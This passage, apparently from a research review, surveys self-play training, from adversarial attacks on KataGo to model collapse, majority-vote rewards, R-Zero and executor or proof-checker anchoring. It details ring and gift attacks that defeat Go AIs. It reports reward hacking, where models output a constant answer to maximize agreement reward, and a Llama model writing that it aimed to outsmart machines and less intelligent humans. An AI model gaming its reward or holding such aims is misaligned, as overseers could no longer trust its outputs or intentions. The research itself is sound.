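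More search helped KataGo but didn't remove the problem. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of continuations a program explores before each move. By Wang and colleagues' estimate, KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used that many visits and didn't have the passing rule. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

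The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats even professionals, so the adversary, KataGo and amateurs form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The spinning-top picture of games suggests that such cycles should become rarer as players approach perfect play. Either KataGo is further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest, or its self-play games covered too few of the strategies possible at its level.

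A human can carry out the attack too. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other players have used the method against several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness isn't specific to KataGo.

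### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and a pair of more ambitious defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's networks at the time used convolutions, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Some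 researchers had suspected that this local processing made large rings of stones hard to recognise.

The table gives the results of ring attacks by adversaries trained against each program.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
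| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries received different amounts of training and the programs differed in strength. They do show that ring attacks still worked against both defences. The vision transformer result makes convolutions an unlikely cause of the vulnerability, and Tseng and colleagues regard self-play itself as a likely remaining cause. They can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might have avoided the problem.

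The nine-round experiment also shows why a test needs fresh opponents. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had played no part in the defence, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. This adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defence had made KataGo harder to attack, especially with more search, but KataGo's results against familiar adversaries overstated how safe it was.

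Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. KataGo would offer the adversary two stones in order to capture one in return, but the superko rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, prevented the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more. The developers added examples of the attack to KataGo's training in February 2024.

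In August 2026, after these experiments, the KataGo project began using transformers to generate its self-play games, and its site lists a transformer as the strongest network with a reliable rating. The published attacks predate these networks, so they don't show how well the new ones resist attack. A higher rating against older KataGo networks won't show this either, and the earlier vision transformer's losses suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to stop such attacks.

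### Exploiters inside AlphaStar's league

If trained adversaries can find weaknesses, developers can include them in training from the start. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a league, a growing collection of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The agents had different aims:

- Main agents tried to beat everyone. They played against themselves and against past members of the league, meeting difficult opponents more often.
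- Main exploiters concentrated on beating the main agents. They didn't need to be good against anyone else.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the league as a whole.

The league saved copies of the exploiters, so the main agents had to keep practising against opponents that had exposed their weaknesses. DeepMind periodically reset the main exploiters to a network trained on human games, which encouraged them to look for new weaknesses instead of refining their attacks on old ones.

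In rock-paper-scissors, exploiters would soon punish a main agent for favouring any one move, so it would do best by mixing all three.

Wang and colleagues suggest that populations of this kind may resist adversaries better than ordinary self-play, but would require more computation. The amount of computation was already a problem in the nine-round KataGo experiment, where training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender. A league also covers only the weaknesses its exploiters happen to find, so a developer still needs to test the main agents against adversaries from outside the league.

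### Do losses far from normal play matter?

Defenders of self-play can reply that nobody plays Go like KataGo's adversaries. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the repair experiments, a KataGo developer explains that such rings are rare in self-play, so the network sees too few to learn how to handle them. The situations also vary enormously, for example in the size of the ring and in whether the stones inside it are safe, doomed or undecided. Fixing one case can leave many others unsolved, and an adversary needs to find only one of them.

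This is a good explanation of the failure, and it also means the failure matters less for some uses. Someone who uses KataGo to review an ordinary game will rarely encounter a ring. The program's rating and its wins against professionals are still reasonable evidence of its strength against opponents who aren't trying to create one.

A position that is rare in self-play may be common against an opponent who wants it. The human attacker on the Go server could bring about rings in game after game using only legal moves. Self-play is poorly suited to finding this kind of error because both sides share it. If neither copy detects that a ring is in danger, neither has a reason to aim for one, and the training data contains too few examples to correct the mistake. KataGo was publicly available for about three years before Wang and colleagues' attack, and they know of no one who had exploited the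 weakness earlier.

Some failures also occur in ordinary positions. The KataGo developer notes that shapes like those in the gift attack occur fairly often in real games, where the superko rule usually makes no difference. KataGo seems to have learned to treat these shapes as harmless and to have missed the rare order of moves that makes them dangerous. In Nim, the five-heap agent makes mistakes after a single unexpected opening move, and the seven-heap agent has trouble with the starting position. After more than 4 million simulations from that position, two of the winning first moves had each received only about 1% of the search.

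## Why does training on self-generated data alone drift?

KataGo's two sides shared a blind spot, but the rules of Go still determined who won each game. A language model that trains on its own text may lack even that check. Its errors become training data for later versions of the model.

The simplest case involves no rewards. One model learns to imitate human text, a second learns from text the first wrote, a third learns from the second's text, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues described the result, which is model collapse in its original sense, in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises it as a gradual loss of information about the real data over successive rounds.

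### How sampling error builds up

Suppose one human document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and the first model reproduces that rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents for the second model to learn from, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a second model that copies the frequencies in its training data will never mention it, and neither will any later model. After ten rounds, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 84%. This can happen without any model making a systematic mistake, because each one copies a finite sample, and a rare item that is missing from one sample can't return in later ones.

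Common features drift as well. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as a random walk. Suppose each model estimates an average from *n* samples, each with variance σ², and every model after the first draws its samples from its predecessor's estimate. Each round adds a new error with variance σ²/*n*, and nothing corrects the earlier errors. After *k* rounds, the variance of the error is *k*σ²/*n*, so the typical error after 100 rounds is ten times as large as after the first.

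Larger samples slow the drift, and samples that grow quickly enough from round to round can keep the total error bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* derives the sample size needed to prevent collapse, and shows that a large estimation bias causes collapse much sooner. Bias accumulates faster because it pushes in the same direction every round, while random errors partly cancel. Over a hundred rounds, random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, while a constant bias of 0.2 adds up to 20.

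The usual reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers can keep the human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proposes adding each new batch of synthetic data to the real data and all earlier synthetic batches. In experiments with language models and image generators, this prevented collapse.

The averaging example shows why. When the *k*th batch arrives, it makes up only 1/*k* of the data, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/*k* as much. The variance after *k* rounds is then

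`(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)`

which never exceeds 1.65 σ²/*n*. After 100 rounds, the typical error is 1.3 times the first round's, instead of ten times. The human data is by then only 1% of the pile, but it still anchors the estimate because every later batch descends from it with little added error.

### Can a model's confidence replace real data?

A model that invents its own questions has no real answers to keep. Fu, Wang and colleagues study this harder case in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (NeurIPS 2025) and prove that errors grow exponentially in recursive training unless there is enough real data. That is much faster than the random walk above, where each round only added an error. Growth becomes exponential if each round also magnifies the existing error. If every round adds one unit of error and enlarges the earlier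 total by 10%, the total after 50 rounds is about 1,160 units instead of 50.

Fu and colleagues then prove that a model can avoid collapse without any real data by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence. The guarantee is conditional, and they specify when training stays stable for language models. The method depends on the model being generally more confident in its good outputs than in its bad ones.

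Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and a filter selects among them using the model's own confidence. If the filter keeps 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, 62 remain and about 90% of them are correct. If it keeps the same share of each, accuracy stays at 70%. If the model is more confident when it is wrong, and the filter keeps half of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, accuracy falls to about 59%.

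*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites both the proof and a result by Qiao and colleagues, who show that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data is biased. It also cites a method that does nearly the opposite of Fu and colleagues' filter. That method ignores individual words that the model already predicts with high confidence, and it allows training on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before the model collapses. Confidence also changes during training. Researchers have long known that a model trained on its own labels becomes overconfident, so a filter that works in the first round may not work in the tenth.

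*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* assumes that an outside verifier, such as a person or a better model, checks the synthetic data. It concludes that retraining then doesn't cause collapse, because the verifier brings new information into the loop.

### When agreement earns the reward

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a confidence filter is the self-consistency reward, which scores each answer by the fraction of the model's answers that match it. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, giving the same wrong answer 10 times and the right answer 6 times. Each wrong answer receives a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and each right answer receives 6/16, or 0.375.

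Common training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the group average, then make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The table compares the agreement reward with rewards based on an answer key and on a majority vote, which gives 1 to the most common answer and 0 to any other.

| Reward | Wrong answer | Right answer | Group average | Wrong, relative to average | Right, relative to average |
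|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agreement | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.531 | +0.094 | −0.156 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| Answer key | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 |

Both forms of voting make the error more likely. Many algorithms also divide by the spread of the rewards in the group. When there are only two different answers, this makes the first two rows identical, even though the agreement reward looks gentler.

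Voting works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the other 12 are all wrong in different ways, each right answer earns a reward of 0.25 and each wrong one 0.0625. Training then favours the correct answer even though the model is right only a quarter of the time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where repeated majority voting leads. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer. If training fully optimises the reward from one vote, the new probability is

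`p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)`

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. In other words, each vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 62.5% rises to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but He and colleagues prove that it ends in the same place on two assumptions: the majority answer stays the same throughout, and every update makes it more likely. The model ends up giving its original majority answer every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

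He and colleagues call this sharpening. It can raise a model's score without adding any knowledge. For example, a model might answer 100 questions. On 60 of them, the majority answer is right and the model gives it 70% of the time. On the other 40, the majority answer is wrong and the model answers correctly 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%. After complete sharpening, the model always gives the majority answer, so its accuracy rises to 60%. Voting helps here because the model's confidence tracks correctness well enough. If the majority were right on only 40 questions, with the same percentages, accuracy would start at 40% and stay there. If it were right on fewer than 40, sharpening would lower accuracy.

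### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model. The model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer served as the label. The researchers compared this with training on answer keys, using three problem sets, and tested the resulting models on separate competition problems.

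At its peak, voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with every collection. With two of the collections, its best score matched that of training with answer keys. With the third, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the answer-key run's final score. It then fell, while the answer-key run kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed with one of the other collections when training went beyond two passes through the data.

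The reward jumped just as test accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Always giving the same answer maximizes the reward, because the reward measures how often the model's answers agree with each other.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. The model could evidently still do some science, but training had taught it to discard the result. Both wrong answers received full reward because all its samples agreed.

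Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. This is sensible, but it means the decision to stop depends on an external evaluator.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would avoid the collapse altogether. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general-purpose model, with five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and tuned each one separately. Nearly every setting eventually degraded, and the most stable combination they found for majority voting lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways:

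- Majority voting and a measure of certainty at each word declined gradually.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word multiplies in another number below one.
- Rewarding low uncertainty averaged over all the words led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

They also trained the model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, rewarding it for low uncertainty. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its initial answer. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

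Sharpening explains the early gains better than it explains the collapse. If each question kept its original majority answer, the model in the example above would settle at 60%. A model that answers 0 to everything no longer gives those majority answers, which violates the first assumption of the proof. Errors must therefore spread from one question to another.

### Why wrong votes can still help

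Training on one question affects the others because they all share the model's weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step adds together the updates from many questions and applies the total to those weights. In the models they measured, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the rest of the batch can outweigh it.

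Whether training on self-generated data alone drifts depends on how the errors in its updates add up. If the useful parts of 256 updates all point in one direction, they add up to 256 units, while 256 unrelated errors of the same size add up to only about 16, as in a random walk. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the useful signal, and a larger batch doesn't help.

Wilson and colleagues measured the errors from majority voting on five models and found them about as unrelated as those from a random reward. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the total update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. To check that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, they corrupted 20% of the labels in an answer key. Random corruption left the direction of training intact. When they instead chose the labels by answer length, the update pointed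 about 73 degrees away from the correct direction.

So in the example of 10 wrong answers against 6 right ones, training on that question alone would strengthen the error, but including it in a varied batch may do little harm. He and colleagues trained separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. Two problems are too few to show much, but Wilson and colleagues have better evidence. Of 66 hard problems on which their model's majority answer was initially wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training by voting on other problems, about three times as many as chance would produce.

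Answer keys still did better than voting, raising the share of 500 held-out problems with a correct majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voting. These runs used a single model and lasted only 20 steps, a period when voting usually works. Even then, errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would predict. A habit of answering 0 would be an extreme case of a shared error, because it pushes every question in the batch the same way.

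If shared errors are the problem, making the votes less alike should help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) does this by having the model also answer a rephrased version of each question. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply during training, while votes that drew on the rephrased questions stayed accurate. Rephrasing exposes answers that depend on the wording, but not misconceptions that produce the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

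### R-Zero's own questions and answers

The voting experiments so far used questions written by people. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also does without human-written questions. It starts with two copies of a language model: a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The two take turns training.

For each question, the Solver gives 10 answers, and the most common one becomes the label. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for writing similar questions. Before the penalty, a question with 5 matching answers earns the full reward of 1, one with 7 earns 0.6, and one with 10 earns nothing. After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those with between 3 and 7 matching answers. The Solver then trains on these questions and earns 1 for each answer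 that matches the label.

The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics tests rose about 6.5 points from 42.6 over the first three rounds, then fell in later rounds. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in models of every size they tried, though the decline began later in larger models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round.

Meanwhile, the accuracy of the labels dropped from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, according to VentureBeat, with a stronger language model as the judge. Some decline is likely because the Challenger's reward is highest for questions that split the Solver's votes evenly, and a vote is least reliable on those questions. An ambiguous question can also split the votes, so the Challenger can earn full reward for a question with no right answer. The filter removes questions with fewer than 3 matching answers partly for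 this reason, but an ambiguous question with a 5–5 split passes.

These labels may not explain the later fall in scores, because the timing doesn't quite fit. Huang and colleagues ran most of their analyses on the 4B model, which was still improving during the three rounds in which label accuracy fell by 16 points. This may be because, as Wilson and colleagues' findings suggest, labels can be wrong fairly often without much harm as long as the mistakes are unrelated. The accuracy figures don't show whether the mistakes became more alike during training.

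Variety also mattered, as the Solver's mathematics score was 3.3 points lower without the penalty for similar questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) responds to R-Zero's problems by giving the Challenger a few human-written examples and mixing human questions into the Solver's training.

### The data-gate experiment

R-Zero checks neither its tasks nor its answers, so its decline doesn't show which omission matters more. Pu and colleagues designed *Survive or Collapse* to separate their effects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in the loop described earlier, in which the solver predicts the output of the proposer's Python programs. Training started from 32 tasks and ran for up to 700 steps.

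Pu and colleagues varied three parts of the loop. The data gate was either on, in its strict setting, or off, in which case it admitted anything the system could parse as a task. The solver's reward came from either the interpreter's output or agreement among the solver's 16 answers. The proposer always got a higher reward when the solver did badly, but they measured the solver's success against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed. The proposer can easily exploit the second measure by claiming a wrong output, which makes a correct solver look unsuccessful.

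The model has already seen a great deal of Python, and some Python programs have unpredictable outputs, so Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression in this language evaluates to exactly one integer. The table gives the accuracy on held-out tasks for the seven configurations they tested.

| Data gate | Proposer's success measure | Solver's reward | Python | Mini-language |
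|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

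On Python, every gated run reached at least 0.67, and every ungated run ended below 0.01. The gated runs also improved at two related skills, working out a program's input from its output and writing code, while the ungated runs collapsed on both.

The ungated runs failed in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it learned to agree on wrong ones. When the interpreter supplied the reward, the task pool filled with programs whose output depends on details like the arbitrary order in which Python stores a set of words. A program that turns such a set into a list may print a different order each time it runs, but the interpreter's record contains only one of them. The solver can't learn to predict which order was recorded, and its failures earn the proposer a high reward.

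More surprisingly, the solver collapsed into its false consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's success was measured by the interpreter. This happened with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made agreement easier for the solver to reach. Both versions ended near zero, so only the speed of collapse differed.

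### What the gate contributes

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability under every reward they tested, and that no reward is sufficient without it. The gate is itself an external evaluator, so this result doesn't show that a model can safely train on its own agreement. Even in the gated run where neither reward used the interpreter's output, Python ran each program twice before the task could enter the pool. The experiment moves the outside check from the answers to the tasks, and it doesn't include a stable loop without an outside check.

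The gate doesn't show the solver which answer is right, yet agreement still led towards the truth. One likely reason is that when a task has a single definite output, correct answers all match, while mistakes can differ, as in the example of 4 right answers and 12 different wrong ones. A program that crashes has no correct output, so any agreement about its output is agreement on an error. A gate of this kind might not be enough for a task where the model's mistakes tend to coincide.

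The mini-language results limit the second half of the conclusion, because solvers with the interpreter's reward survived there without the gate, scoring 0.50 and 0.58 compared with 0.53 before training. Pu and colleagues explain that the language itself replaces the gate, because its expressions can't have ambiguous values. Together, the two experiments suggest that something outside the model, such as a filter or the design of the task language, has to ensure that tasks have definite answers. Definite values alone didn't protect solvers rewarded for agreement, which still collapsed in the mini-language when the pool was open to expressions that have no value, such as a division by zero.

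Each score in the mini-language experiment comes from 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are much larger than that, but the ungated solver's 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the gated solvers' 0.60 to 0.63. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the gate helps a solver that already receives the interpreter's reward.

### A leaking gate

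Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates that admitted each task that failed their check with a fixed probability, the leak rate. They tried seven leak rates from 0 to 100%, using the version in which neither reward came from the interpreter.

A small leak affected the training signal first. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks widened from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out tasks of the same kind barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

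A developer could easily have missed this collapse. Pu and colleagues also used a mixed benchmark, which averages the output-prediction tasks with easier and less closely related ones. At a leak rate of 40%, the mixed score was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 measured before training. It fell below that starting value only at a leak rate of 70%. Comparing the score only with its starting value partly hides the failure, since the strictly gated run scored 0.619 on the same benchmark. Someone who had run both would have seen that the leaking version was doing badly, but only the separate output-prediction score showed that the model had lost the skill it was practising.

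In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strictly gated run until step 400, but fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run, and was 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686. They conclude that relaxing the gate doesn't help even once training has stabilised. The size of the drop is puzzling because the run with a 5% leak from the beginning averaged 0.668 in its late stage. Training may vary considerably from run to run at this leak rate, which would also make the exact threshold between 20% and 40% uncertain.

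In experiments with fixed sets of tasks, training tolerated a moderate amount of error in the verifier. Pu and colleagues argue that a self-play loop is more fragile, because a bad task that enters the pool also influences the tasks the proposer writes next.

### Running out of new tasks

Learning stopped even with a perfect gate. When the interpreter supplied both rewards, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was contributing new problems. It then improved more slowly until about step 440 by practising on problems already in the pool, before stagnating. Late in the strictly gated run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's 128 attempts per step entered the pool, which is about one new task per step.

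The share of tasks admitted stayed flat for gate leak rates up to 20%, and rose only in the runs that collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the limit to a shortage of tasks at the right level of difficulty for the solver.

Liu and colleagues offer a way to measure this kind of exhaustion. They define learnable information as the structure in a set of data that a model with limited size and computing time can extract and reuse. The definition comes from data compression. To transmit some data *X*, one can first send a model *P* that captures its patterns, and then send whatever the model fails to predict. The total length is

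`length of P + average of log(1 / P(X))`

The learnable information is the length of the model that minimizes this total within the computing budget, and the second term is what still looks random. A page of zeros has almost none of either, while a page of random digits has plenty of randomness but no patterns to learn. A useful training task lies between these extremes. Its position depends on the learner, since a stronger model can find patterns where a weaker one finds only noise.

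In practice, Liu and colleagues train a model on the data and record its prediction error, in bits, for each token (a word or part of a word) on first encounter and again after training. A token whose error falls from 5 bits to 2 contributes 3 bits of learnable information. A token whose error stays at 5 bits contributes nothing, and neither does one that was already easy to predict.

They applied this measure to a self-play loop modelled on Absolute Zero, a system that trains on three kinds of coding task. Tasks that give an input and an output and ask for the program contained much more learnable information than tasks that ask for a missing input or output. Over successive rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated widely instead of rising. The solver also got worse, and the proposer's problems fell into a few repeated patterns.

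These experiments are small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated. It also counts any structure in the data, whether or not that structure helps with the task, so it can't replace a test of accuracy. But it does distinguish two problems that look the same on a flat accuracy curve. A loop may be training on wrong answers, or on correct answers to questions from which the model no longer learns anything. An interpreter can correct only the first problem. Liu and colleagues and Pu and colleagues both suggest bringing in outside material, but neither group tested whether this would restart learning.

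## How do code executors and proof checkers keep language-model self-play anchored?

R-Zero relies on a model's own votes to mark its answers. Other self-play systems give the marking to a code executor, such as the Python interpreter, or a proof checker, such as Lean. Their training loops have five steps in common:

1. The proposer writes a task, usually after seeing some earlier tasks as examples.
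2. A program checks that the task is valid, for example that its code runs.
3. The solver attempts the task several times.
4. The program marks each attempt.
5. Training makes the solver's correct answers more likely. It also changes the proposer, or the examples in its prompt, according to how often the solver succeeded.

Checking answers with a program keeps self-play anchored, but the model still influences what it practises, and a correct answer doesn't show that the question was worth asking. Much of the work on these systems therefore goes into getting the proposer to generate useful questions.

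### The reward for difficulty

A solver learns little from a task that is much too easy or much too hard. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, they all earn the same reward, and a training algorithm that compares each attempt with the average has nothing to reinforce. The rewards vary most when half the attempts succeed, and R-Zero gives its Challenger the highest reward at that point.

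Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a different rule. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer receives

`reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise`

When the solver attempts a task eight times, the reward for that task is 0.875 if it succeeds once, 0.5 if it succeeds four times, and 0 if it always or never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest for a task the solver gets right only once.

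Their description fits better once luck comes into it. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*. Over *n* attempts, the proposer's average reward is

`(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n`

The second term is the chance that every attempt fails, which costs the proposer the whole reward. For eight attempts, the averages are:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 50% | 90% |
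|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average reward | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The best task for the proposer is one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 32 attempts, the best success rate falls to about 11%, because more attempts make the solver more likely to solve a hard task at least once.

This kind of reward measures only how often the solver succeeds, so a proposer can earn it either with a task that teaches something new or with a familiar task made needlessly complicated.

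### Absolute Zero's three coding tasks

Absolute Zero builds all its tasks from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Each type of task hides one of the three. For a program that squares a number, with input 3 and output 9, the tasks would be:

- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input 3, and predicts the output. The executor has already run the program, so it only needs to compare the answer with 9.
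- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output 9, and looks for an input. The executor runs the program on the solver's answer, so both 3 and −3 are correct.
- **Induction:** The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The executor tests it on other pairs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that merely lists the examples fails.

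Deduction and abduction tasks must pass the same two-run test that Pu and colleagues use in their strict data gate. A filter also rejects programs that use certain sensitive packages. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong but properly formatted answer, and −1 for a badly formatted one.

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks written by people. They mainly compared them with models that learned from human-made problems. All the models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model.

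| Model | Training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None beyond its original training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero, from the Coder model | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 coding problems | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 mathematics and coding problems | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

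Absolute Zero, which trained on coding problems it wrote itself, has the best overall score, ahead of models trained on human-made problems. Its lead in coding is only 0.3 points, and one or two more correct answers on the smallest coding benchmark could reverse it. In mathematics, three of the four models trained on human-made mathematics problems did better than Absolute Zero.

Training only on code still produced large gains in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues report gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points for their two main models, compared with an average of 0.65 for models trained on human-made coding problems. The average exaggerates the contrast, because most of those models started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less to gain. The two that started from the same Coder model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still well below its gain of 15.2.

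Some of this ability may already have been in the original model. Zhao and colleagues used self-play to raise the base version of Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. The instruction-tuned version from Qwen's developers, which had more conventional training, scores 46.7.

The plain model was also used to test parts of the loop. Practising only deduction lowered the overall score from 46.8 to 43.3, while leaving the proposer untrained lowered it by only 1.4 points. In this system, the variety of tasks seems to matter more than teaching the proposer to find the right difficulty.

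The executor checks answers but not the reasoning behind them. While working on a task, a Llama model that Zhao and colleagues trained with the same method wrote that its aim was to outsmart machines and less intelligent humans. The reward does not discourage such text if the final answer is right.

### What a proof checker guarantees

An executor shows what a program does on particular inputs, while a proof checker can establish that a statement holds in every case. In Lean, the user writes a theorem in a formal language and builds a proof from steps called tactics. A component called the kernel then checks the complete proof. If the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, assuming the kernel has no faults.

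Lean also allows placeholders for unfinished steps and lets users add axioms. A training system has to rule these out, since a model could otherwise prove anything by assuming it. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, runs each finished proof through a separate copy of the standard Lean program and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. For example, someone might write that *n* − 1 is less than *n* for every natural number *n*. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero and subtraction never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0 and the statement is false. Conversely, if a theorem has contradictory assumptions, such as that *x* is both greater than 2 and less than 1, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such *x* exists.

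A statement can also match what its author meant and still be useless for training. Lean will confirm that 7,431 + 5,296 = 12,727, but a model that already knows how to add won't learn anything from proving it. A person or a system therefore has to choose statements that are worth proving.

### Conjectures at the edge of the prover's ability

In *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a pretrained language model called the Self-play Theorem Prover acts as both a conjecturer, which proposes problems, and a prover, which solves them. The conjecturer writes a new conjecture related to an existing theorem. The prover makes many attempts to prove it, Lean checks them, and the prover learns from the valid proofs. The conjecturer learns from the conjectures that the prover could only just prove, so the difficulty it aims for rises as the prover improves.

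*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the conjecturer and prover as cooperative, and points out that most theory about self-play concerns players with opposing interests. A proof that two chess players will approach a Nash equilibrium doesn't show that a conjecturer will help a prover reach new theorems.

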